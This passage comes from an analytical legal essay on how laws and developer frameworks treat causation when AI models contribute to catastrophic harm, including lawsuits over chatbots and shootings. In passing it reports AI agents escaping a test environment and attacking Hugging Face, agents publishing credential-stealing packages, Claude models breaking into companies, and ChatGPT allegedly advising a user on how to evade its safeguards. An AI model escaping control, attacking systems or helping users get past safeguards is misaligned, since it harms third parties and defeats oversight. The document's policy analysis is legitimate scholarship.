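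Meta begins with simple hacking challenges. If the model has at least a 75 percent chance of solving them within ten attempts in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and delays deployment until it has run harder tests. This is a low bar, since a model that solves a challenge on 13 percent of attempts has a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten. The rating becomes firm if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off any alarms. Neither test has a control group. Both show that the model is sufficient for a large part of an attack, which Meta treats as evidence of a substantial contribution.

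Meta made the consequences of a high rating milder as it broadened the wording. In 2025, the Critical level was labeled "Stop development" and the High level "Do not release", although Meta could lower a model's rating by adding safeguards. The labels are now "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". A company can accept a broad trigger that requires it to add safeguards, but it would be much less willing to stop work on every model that could substantially contribute to a cyberattack.

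### SB 53: a loose test for planning, a stricter one for reporting

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities "will materially contribute to" death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, do not explain "materially". One exclusion covers "harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so the legislature evidently thought that a model could cause a harm without contributing materially to it.

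The phrase is therefore narrower than the but-for test because it leaves out trivial causes even when they are necessary, like the translation tool that let the grid attackers read an error message. It is probably also broader, because it can include a model that contributed heavily to a harm that would have happened anyway.

However, the grid attack falls outside the definition in all four variants, whatever "materially" means. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". Model A did none of these. It wrote a program for people who knew what they wanted and ran it themselves. If the group had told A to shut down the grid and left it to plan and carry out the attack alone, the law would probably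 apply.

SB 53 uses different words for the incidents that developers must report. They must report theft of a model's weights that "results in" death or bodily injury, and loss of control "causing" either. In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court read "results from" as a but-for test. That case concerned a criminal sentence, so a Californian court might read a reporting duty more broadly. But under that test, a developer might not have to report that criminals had stolen its model and used it in a deadly attack if other models had made the theft unnecessary.

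The law thus seems to apply a looser causal test to planning than to reporting. Reporting should have the looser test, because a developer has to report soon after an incident, when nobody knows what the attackers would have done without the AI system, and an unnecessary report does little harm.

Two proposals would avoid the problem for some incidents by dropping the causal question. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recommends amending SB 53 so that developers would report any theft of unreleased weights, autonomous cyberattack by a model or escape by a model from its developer's controls, whether or not harm followed. For deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage in the law's risk categories, the test would be whether a model "materially contributes". The July 2026 text of the federal FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori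 Trahan, 2026) copies much of SB 53's list of incidents but counts theft of weights and loss of control of a model even without death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. The drafters would not have needed "materially enabled" if they had thought "caused" was broad enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

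The wording of state laws may matter for some time. A federal draft in June 2026 included a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

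### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, such as a person's death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A single death is enough, so the grid attack would easily meet the threshold for harm.

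The word "indirectly" allows a longer causal chain, including harm that reaches the victim through other software and arguably through another person's act. It does not settle whether the harm must depend on the model. In variant (b), it is natural to say that A's program led to the blackout even though B would have produced one too, but a provider's lawyer could argue otherwise.

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why the looser chain matters. About 1,200 AI agents were involved in the escape from the test environment, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the work, and the AI Act may not apply to a model that never reaches the EU market. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, also took part. The Institute for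 Law & AI argues that Sol's involvement could trigger the reporting duty for the whole incident, because the triggering model does not have to be a direct cause. Under a strict necessity test, someone would first have to establish whether the internal model would have succeeded without Sol. If so, there might have been no duty to report either model.

OpenAI reported the attack, but the act's list of harms creates more doubt than its causal phrase about whether such an attack counts. The act covers "serious harm to property", which appears to mean physical property, so a break-in that affects only data may not count. The European Commission's guidelines and its code of practice for general-purpose AI, neither of which is binding, both add serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code is triggered when a model's "involvement" led to one. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 in which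 its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### Strict liability for harm "caused by" a model

Legislators who want to compensate victims have a harder choice, because a finding of causation can cost a developer billions. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for American states from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm "caused by" their models. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Claimants would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The grid attack would meet the infrastructure threshold regardless of how many people died.

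The bill does not define "caused by", so a court would presumably use its state's ordinary rules, which are the but-for test and, in some states, an exception for several sufficient causes. Model A's developer would be liable in variant (a), unless the court accepted an argument based on the group's own criminal decision, and in variant (c) if the court followed section 27 of the third Restatement. Liability is less certain in variants (b) and (d). Moore's survey found that courts hold people liable in all four patterns, but those defendants were culpable, and a court may be less willing to interpret causation broadly against a developer that did nothing wrong.

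The bill also lets deaths accumulate over 12 months, which brings back the problem of statistical evidence. Suppose 900 people die in a year after following advice from one developer's medical chatbot, and 780 of them would have been expected to die without it. The 120 excess deaths pass the bill's threshold of 100, but the lower bound on the probability of necessity for each person is only 120/900, or about 13 percent. Each family would still need other evidence that the chatbot had killed its relative. The deaths could therefore count as a catastrophe under the bill even though no individual claimant could recover anything, unless courts accept statistical proof for the group as a whole.

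The bill uses causal contribution to divide damages between developers. Suppose one developer trains a model and publishes its weights, and another retrains it to write industrial control software, which attackers then use. The victims could recover all their damages from either developer, and the one that paid could claim a share from the other based on "proportionate causal contribution". If both developers' work was necessary, each has a Shapley value of one half. Under the bill, courts would instead consider the degree to which each developer's work was a proximate cause, its contribution to how the model was deployed, and how close its actions were to the harm in time and function. Proximate cause is normally a yes-or-no question, so it is unclear how a court would measure its degree. Considering closeness in time would tend to shift the cost to the second developer, even if nearly all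 the dangerous ability came from the first.

In variant (c), A and B come from unrelated developers. The bill's joint liability applies within one "chain of development", meaning the developers who built or modified the same model. A developer held liable can seek a contribution from "other responsible developers", but it is unclear whether these include the maker of a separate model used in the same attack.

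Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, puts the burden of proving causation on a developer that blames someone else's changes to its model. To escape liability as the manufacturer, the developer must prove that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration was "the proximate cause" of the harm. The developer therefore loses if nobody can tell what the unaltered model would have done. Victims need only show that a developer's conduct was "a proximate cause", so they can succeed when a harm had several causes, while the developer apparently has to show that the alteration displaced all the others.

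Congress is also considering liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. On that description, it would cover incidents like the Claude models' break-ins at real companies, where nobody meant to attack an outsider. It would probably not cover the grid attack, in which the group intended the harm and ran the program itself. As with SB 53, the way AI was involved in the catastrophe could determine whether the law applies before anyone asks whether the AI was necessary.

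### The phrases applied to the grid attack

The table assumes that each text covers the kind and size of the harm. For SB 53, this means assuming the models carried out the attack themselves.

| Text and operative phrase | (a) Only A would have served | (b) B available but unused | (c) A and B used, each enough | (d) Three used, any two enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025, Critical: "uniquely enable" | Yes | No | No | No |
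| Meta, Version 2, High: "substantially contribute" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk: "materially contribute" | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| SB 53, incidents: "results in", "causing" | Yes | Open | Open | No, if courts follow *Burrage* |
| EU AI Act: "directly or indirectly leads to" | Yes | Probably | Probably | Open |
| ARCH Act: "caused by" | Yes | Open | Yes, where courts follow section 27 | Open |

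The entries for SB 53's incident wording differ because *Burrage* dealt only with drugs that would not have killed the victim on their own. In (b) and (c), A's program was enough by itself to cause the harm, so the decision leaves those cases open. In (d), it was not enough by itself, so a court that followed *Burrage* would apply the but-for test, which A fails.

Meta's later wording gives the same answer in (b) as in (a) because an assessor looks at A's abilities before release, when the attack has not happened and the variants are hard to tell apart. The "probably" in (d) reflects doubt about whether disabling one set of substations is "substantial" when the attackers need to disable two. Under the bills and statutes, a regulator or court would resolve this kind of doubt, while at Meta that falls to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who assign the ratings.

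### The case for strict wording and for loose wording

Strict wording gives people fair notice because a developer can understand what it means for an attack to be impossible without its model, even if it cannot easily find out whether this is true. "Materially" and "substantially" leave unclear how large a contribution has to be, a question Justice Scalia raised in *Burrage*. Such words can also mislead jurors, as the court in *Doull* feared.

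Loose wording also exposes suppliers of general-purpose tools to liability. The grid attackers presumably used an operating system, a search engine and a cloud service, and the NESS test would count each of these as a cause if the attack as planned could not have worked without it. Negligence law protects the suppliers because they did nothing careless. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so a strict liability law has to limit who is liable in some other way. The ARCH Act makes only frontier developers liable and exempts independent cloud providers, toolmakers, distributors, deployers and ordinary users. This protects general-purpose tools better than a necessity test does, because it covers them even when they were necessary. It does not protect a frontier model that is itself a general-purpose tool, and the drafters clearly intended that.

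Strict wording fails when tools are interchangeable. Suppose five developers each release a model that can write the sabotage program, which nobody could have written before. None of the five models uniquely enables the attack, so all five developers could truthfully report that their models were below Meta's 2025 threshold for Critical. If only one developer had released such a model, that model would have been Critical. Fewer models therefore meet the threshold as dangerous models become more common.

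Competing developers tend to reach similar abilities within months of each other, so their tools will probably be interchangeable in most cases. Loose wording is therefore the better default, provided that the rule's consequences are proportionate and some test other than causation excludes people who should not be responsible. Numerical tests like Meta's can make vague words more predictable, but a developer that sets its own numbers can set them too high.

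### Matching the test to the purpose

Reporting duties need the loosest causal test, and often none, because a regulator wants to hear about a stolen model or an escaped agent before anyone has worked out what it caused. Observable events are better triggers than causal judgements, since a developer cannot avoid reporting them by optimistically assuming that any harm would have happened without its model. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes a broad duty to report easier to accept.

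Deployment decisions concern harm that has not yet happened, so they should depend on how much the model would raise the chance of a successful attack and how much damage could follow. "Substantially contribute" suits this purpose if the developer states its baseline. A necessity test still helps set priorities, because the case for delaying deployment is strongest when a model is the only one that could enable an attack. Withholding it would then prevent the attack for as long as no other model could enable it.

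In a claim for compensation, necessity should not be the only way to prove causation, because victims could then lose against two developers who each supplied enough help to bring down the grid. A contribution test such as NESS avoids that result. Courts still need but-for reasoning to decide how much the developers owe. If a cruder attack would have killed 20 of the 60 victims anyway, proving contribution does not settle whether the developers should pay for all 60 deaths or only for 40.

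Punishment calls for the strictest causal test, because a vague causal word is hardest to defend when someone's liberty or a very large fine depends on it. This makes the ARCH Act's penalties its weakest part. A state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure. In a case like variant (d), where the bill leaves unclear whether model A was a cause of the grid attack, A's developer could face an unlimited penalty without having been careless.

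A legislature can avoid the counterfactual question by punishing the breach of a safety rule instead of the catastrophe. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors propose civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. To penalise a developer for skipping a required test, a regulator would have to prove that the developer skipped it, but not what attackers would have done if the developer had run it.

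## Harms that pass through another person's decision

In variant (a) of the grid attack, only model A could have supplied the sabotage program, so A was necessary for the blackout. Its developer might still not be liable to the victims, because a criminal group chose to run the program. That choice is an intervening act, meaning a free decision by another person that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. American lawyers call an intervening act a superseding cause when it ends the defendant's responsibility. The doctrine is part of proximate cause, so it matters only if the defendant's conduct was a factual cause.

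### When someone else's choice ends responsibility

In *Watson v. Kentucky and Indiana Bridge and Railroad* (1910), a railway carelessly derailed a tank car, petrol ran into the street, and a man struck a match, setting off an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man was merely careless, but not if he meant to start a fire, even though the spill was necessary for the explosion in both cases.

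Section 449 of the second Restatement of Torts makes an exception for conduct that is negligent because another person is likely to act in a certain way. If that person then does so, the act does not free the defendant from liability, even if it is a crime. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried a young woman past her station, and the conductor told her to walk back through a place known to be dangerous, where two men raped her. The Virginia court held that the railway could be liable despite the men's crimes, because the risk of an attack made it careless to leave her there.

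If releasing model A without a filter was careless because criminals might ask it for sabotage programs, the fact that a criminal group did so is no defence for the developer. This reasoning would not apply if the developer's only fault were training A on customers' private emails. Even if A could not have written the program without that training, the risk of sabotage is not what made using the emails wrongful.

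Section 449 shifts the argument from the criminal's choice to the developer's carelessness. It is harder to apply under strict liability, because liability does not depend on careless conduct whose hazards a court could identify. A court applying a law like the ARCH Act would instead have to ask which dangers the legislature meant to address, and in a bill about catastrophic misuse of AI, those presumably include criminal acts.

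### Claims that a chatbot helped

Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that, by September 2026, OpenAI was facing more than 50 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had harmed its users or people around them. According to a law journal article, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence and wrongful death claims are likely to depend on causation and the facts of each case.

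Several suits concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman who sued in federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A woman whose husband died in the attack alleges that ChatGPT helped to plan it, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Reese Gourley, a student whom the gunman shot, filed another suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

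OpenAI's arguments about knowledge and duty bear on the intervening act, but not on whether the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT. A judge could accept them and dismiss the case without considering factual causation. Section 449 concerns the likelihood of a kind of act, and a company can foresee that some users will plan shootings without foreseeing this one. If the plaintiffs can show that the likelihood of such acts made the chatbot's design careless, the gunman's decision probably won't end their case. They would still have to show that he would not have carried out the attack, or would have hurt fewer people, if OpenAI had been careful.

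Jay Edelson, a lawyer for plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases, has tried to answer the objection that a killer could have used another tool. "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'", he said, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). He was arguing that a search engine could not have adequately replaced the chatbot, but even if he is right, another chatbot might have.

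The plaintiffs in the 30 Tumbler Ridge suits filed in September also accuse OpenAI of giving the attacker "substantial assistance and encouragement", a phrase from the law of aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting requires a significant contribution, but not necessarily a decisive one. This makes causation easier to prove, but the plaintiffs have to prove more about what OpenAI knew. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an aiding claim against social media companies whose services terrorists had used, because the companies had not consciously participated in the attack at issue.

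*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user in California, in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). In its reply that November, OpenAI said that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). It also said that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors dating from several years before he first used ChatGPT. Neither account is a court finding.

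His history of suicidal thoughts and the chatbot's influence could both have been necessary causes of his death, so the history does not by itself rule out the chatbot as a cause. A person's vulnerability may be the reason an outside influence was so dangerous. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so the history raises the probability that he would have died anyway but leaves it far from certain. The history would defeat the but-for test only if he would probably have died at about the same time without the conduct his parents complain of.

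How much the 100 referrals matter depends on which counterfactual we use. Without ChatGPT, Raine would have received neither the alleged advice nor the referrals, and he could conceivably have been worse off. But his parents' negligence claim requires a comparison with a world in which OpenAI corrected only its careless conduct. Raine would still have received the referrals in that world, so they are weak evidence that removing the advice would have changed nothing.

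Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals whose job included preventing it. The hospital exception rests on much the same reasoning as section 449. OpenAI has also argued that Raine broke its terms of use. Edelson replied, according to Gizmodo, that Raine was using ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. If a reasonable developer would have designed its safeguards for distressed teenagers who ignore the rules, a teenager's breach of those rules should not excuse a developer that lacked such safeguards, though it could still reduce the damages.

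### Failing to warn the police

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also fault OpenAI for not telling the police after its automated system flagged the account of the attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar, in June 2025, allegedly for "gun violence activity and attack planning". OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another. British Columbia's government has sued over the same failure, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

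OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police. In December 2026 a judge ruled that most of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations could become public, but no court had ruled on OpenAI's liability. A hearing on the company's motion to dismiss is due in February 2027 (EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)).

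Intervening acts are rarely the main difficulty in a failure-to-warn case. If OpenAI had a duty to report dangerous users, its purpose was to prevent violence by those users, so section 449 would apply. The harder questions are whether the duty existed and whether a report would have made a difference. CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic, says that Parliament has set no clear legal framework for what AI companies must do when they detect dangerous behaviour.

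The leading American case on such duties is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained the patient at the psychologist's request, but they decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. He killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that therapists may have a duty to protect a patient's intended victim. OpenAI may be trying to distinguish its case from *Tarasoff* when it says that more than 10,000 of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff.

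*Tarasoff* also shows that telling the police may not be enough. For OpenAI's silence to have been necessary for the deaths at Tumbler Ridge, a report in June 2025 would have had to set off a chain of events like this:

1. The report reaches officers who can work out who the user is and where she lives.
2. They consider it serious enough to visit her or investigate.
3. They find legal grounds for a lasting measure, such as removing guns from the home or arranging psychiatric treatment.
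4. The measure still has an effect eight months later.
5. She does not find other weapons or another way to attack.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of happening if the previous ones do. The chance that all of them happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the claim would fail under the usual civil standard of more likely than not. For the combined chance to exceed 50 percent, each step would need a chance above 87 percent.

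This calculation could be too pessimistic, because the police might have prevented the attack in more than one way. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that they would visit, and a visit could have led them to remove the guns, arrange treatment or alert the school. If each measure independently had a 30 percent chance of preventing the attack, the overall chance of prevention would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.7³), or about 53 percent. All these figures are invented, and reasonable people could disagree about them by more than enough to move the result across 50 percent.

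The released conversations may show what OpenAI knew and could have told the police, but they cannot show what the police would have done. To judge that, a court would need to know whether officers already knew about the attacker, what powers they had and how they had treated similar reports. Weichel reports that OpenAI argues for trying the cases in British Columbia because they involve local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. A defence lawyer could use the same factors to argue that a report to the police would have achieved nothing.

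The answer also depends on how much of OpenAI's conduct we correct in the counterfactual. Edelson, the plaintiffs' law firm, quotes the company's policy for reporting users to the police as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*). If staff misapplied a sound policy, correcting the mistake would have added one report. If the policy itself was too strict, a better one would have produced many more reports, most of them about people who would never have hurt anyone, and the police might have paid less attention to each.

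A later report would have had a better chance of leading to urgent action. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, alleges in an amended complaint described by EconoTimes that the attacker's last exchange with ChatGPT took place on the day of the shooting and was titled "School Shooting Timing". If OpenAI had detected and reported the second account shortly before the attack, nobody would have to guess whether a measure taken in June would have lasted until February. But the company says it found that account only after the attacker's name became public. The plaintiffs would have to show that a careful company would have found it in time for the police to act.

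Stacey also alleges that ChatGPT advised the attacker to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. Because this claim concerns active help, the question is what the attacker would have done without the advice. OpenAI answers that the model declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. Those figures may help OpenAI rebut the claim that ChatGPT assisted her, but they are less useful against the claim that it should have warned someone, because each refusal could also have been a sign of trouble.

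A contribution test does little for plaintiffs in a failure-to-warn case. In variant (c) of the grid attack, an investigator can trace what each program did to the substations even though neither was necessary. An unsent report has no such effects to trace. Courts generally require proof that the harm depended on the failure to warn, so a company will usually escape liability for not sending a warning that would have been ignored. If the police would have ignored a report from OpenAI, we could say that OpenAI's silence and the police's unresponsiveness were each enough to prevent a rescue, much as a driver may fail to use brakes that a mechanic has failed to repair, but the police never had a report to ignore.

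### When a human approves the target

Military targeting is a case in which a human formally makes the final decision. At the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

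Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Next Web reported in June that Maven had been using Anthropic's Claude, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision.

An AI system's recommendation can be necessary for a strike even when a human officer approved the strike. If the officer would not have approved it without the recommendation, both the recommendation and the approval were necessary. The approval is also not clearly an intervening act, because that doctrine is strongest when a person knows what they are doing, and an officer who mistakes a school for a military target has not knowingly chosen to attack a school.

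An investigator applying a but-for test would first need to know how the school got on the target list. If human analysts had listed it years earlier and the AI only passed the entry along, the error would probably have occurred without AI. The AI might have been necessary if it selected the building itself, or if it moved up an old entry that planners would otherwise not have acted on. The investigator would also need to know which parts of the system handled the entry, since Maven could have been necessary even if Claude was not.

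AI could also have been necessary for the harm without making any mistake. Suppose analysts working without it would have processed 100 targets on the first day instead of more than 1,000. They might not have reached the school for a week, and by then someone might have noticed that the intelligence was out of date, or the children might have been elsewhere. But commanders might have put the school among the first 100 targets even without AI. The records that could settle this include the order in which planners considered targets, the time they spent on each and the results of any later checks.

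The investigator would also have to establish what the approving officer saw and what the officer would have done with better information. If the officer had a few seconds to decide and a screen that did not show the date of the intelligence, a more careful procedure could well have prevented the strike. If someone had warned that the building was a school and the officer approved the strike anyway, a better AI recommendation might have changed nothing. Without such facts, the investigator could not tell from "the AI chose the target" or "a human made the decision" whether the AI was necessary or irrelevant to the strike.

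### Whom people name as the cause

When a jury decides such a case, its answer may depend on how ordinary people assign causes. Carro and Lagnado ran five online experiments on this, with 50 British and American participants in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a version of the bank-hacking story and rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the harm on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. A low estimate means the participant considered that party close to necessary.

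| What happened in the story | Causal rating: human | Causal rating: AI | Likelihood of losses without the human | Likelihood of losses without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 | 23 | 31 |
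| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 22 | 46 |

When one party chose to hack without an order from the other, participants rated that party as both more causal and more necessary. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as more causal in either role, but their estimates of necessity for the human and the AI did not differ significantly. An AI that carried out the order received a causal rating of 62, compared with 84 for a human who did so, but participants thought the losses were about as likely without the AI as without the human.

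Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human who follows an order, because a human could refuse. This resembles the legal idea that a free choice breaks the chain of causation. When the AI itself chose to hack, the user's rating was much lower, almost as if another person's decision had intervened. The law would not treat the AI's choice that way, because an AI system is not a person who can answer for the harm.

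In the fourth experiment, some participants read that the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer had released it anyway to beat competitors. They gave the developer a causal rating of 78 and the AI that carried out the attack 54. Yet they put the likelihood of the losses at 29 without the developer and 24 without the AI, so they did not consider the developer more necessary. Other participants, who read that the developer had skipped the tests, gave the developer a causal rating of 82.

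Mentioning the developer lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the user had only asked for money. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model and a separate tool that acted on the model's instructions. The causal rating for a user who had only asked for money was 25, about half the rating when the story described a single AI. But the estimated likelihood of the losses without the user also fell, from 41 to 31, so the user seemed, if anything, more necessary. Participants appear to have divided a limited amount of causation among the parties, although nobody had asked them to.

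Jurors' intuitions therefore probably depend only partly on necessity. They also seem to depend on who made a free choice, who broke a rule and how many parties appear in the story. In a suit over a shooting, the killer's conspicuous choice would help the developer. Evidence that the developer had ignored a warning would help the plaintiffs, even if heeding the warning would not have prevented the attack.

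Unlike jurors, participants in the experiments answered without a judge's instructions or a group discussion. None of the stories involved an idle substitute or a failure to warn the police, so the results do not show how a jury would decide variant (b) or the Tumbler Ridge cases. They do show that people can give different answers about causation and necessity when asked about each separately. A judge who wants a jury to apply the but-for test could therefore ask it separately, on the verdict form, whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness.

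## Proving the counterfactual after an incident

To decide whether a harm would have happened without an AI system, a jury needs evidence about events that never took place. In the grid case, the victims would have to show both what model A did and what the criminal group would have done without it. The system's own records help mostly with the first.

### What the system's records can show

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep three kinds of records for investigators. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. System documentation includes a list of what changed between versions. Tool records cover what the model did with a browser, a database or a bank account. With good logs, an investigator could match the program A wrote to the one on the substation computers.

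The logs may no longer exist by the time anyone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage unless the law required storage. Under a policy like this, the requests that a developer's filters miss are among the first to be deleted, even though a negligence claim would be about a missed request.

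How much an investigator can prove also depends on what they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant steers customers towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm has its logs and the documents the assistant consulted. It can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, but it cannot examine the model. An outside regulator has only the assistant's answers, and later learns that the developer has updated the model.

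Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it vanishes. The contents of a chip's memory may not outlast a single request, and the full text the model received is usually lost unless someone logged it. The weights and training data last longest, but they normally stay with the developer. The developer is also the likely defendant in a lawsuit, so victims may have to get their best evidence from it.

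### What the attackers would have done

A's records look the same whether or not model B was available, so evidence about the alternative has to come mainly from the group, for example from computers the police seize.

The group's earlier attempts are probably the most informative evidence investigators could find. If the group spent three months trying to write its own program, failed, and then succeeded within a week of getting access to system A, then A was probably necessary for an attack at that time. The inference is weaker if the group was already making steady progress, or if the grid's defences had changed in the meantime. The members' skills also matter. A group that included a former control engineer might have managed without A, while a group with no programmers would have needed some substitute for it.

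Other tools on the computers can support either conclusion. A copy of B with a half-written sabotage program in its history would suggest variant (b), in which B was ready to use. A copy that nobody had ever run would be much weaker evidence, because the group might not have been able to get anything useful out of it.

Refusals by other systems are evidence for variant (a), particularly if the group turned to A after B refused. But attackers often rephrase their requests, so the investigator needs to know how many times the group tried B and whether it gave up. If the group never approached B, someone would have to test B with the requests the group sent to A.

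A fuller test would repeat the task with people. Suppose investigators build a copy of the substation network and recruit 40 teams about as skilled as the group. All of them get the other tools the police found, but only half get A. If 16 of the 20 teams with A succeed and 4 of the 20 without it do, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is (80 − 20)/80, or 75 percent. With so few teams, a rough 95 percent interval for that bound runs from 38 to 90 percent. The test would be expensive for such an imprecise estimate, but a civil court might still accept the result because it only has to decide what is more likely than not.

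Rerunning only the model takes less work, but it requires the version the group used, with the same settings, instructions and tools. Anthropic had all of these when it reran its models from partway through its test incidents. Outsiders usually lack them. Even a faithful rerun may give a different answer because of randomness. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record linking a behaviour to the exact version and circumstances that produced it.

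### Open weights and missing logs

A developer that publishes a model's weights receives no record of what people do with their copies. Any logs belong to the attackers, who can delete them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. This can happen even when a model's weights are private, but open weights make it more likely.

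Investigators can test the same version of an open-weight model years after an attack, because the published file does not change. The hard part is finding out which model the attackers used and whether they had modified it.

Ramakrishnan argues that a developer can benefit from choosing the riskier form of release because victims must prove causation. Suppose an online-only release has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and victims would have an 80 percent chance of proving the model's role. Under strict liability, the developer's expected payout is $8 million. Publishing the weights raises the chance of the loss to 3 percent but cuts victims' chance of proving the model's role to 10 percent. The expected payout falls to $3 million, although the expected harm triples.

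Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court may decide that choosing the riskier release without a good reason was itself careless. If the chance of a finding of carelessness were 30 percent for the online release and 90 percent for the published weights, the expected bills would be $2.4 million and $2.7 million, making the safer online release slightly cheaper. But this offset depends on victims being able to identify the model, and if they could do so only 5 percent of the time, publishing the weights would be cheaper again.

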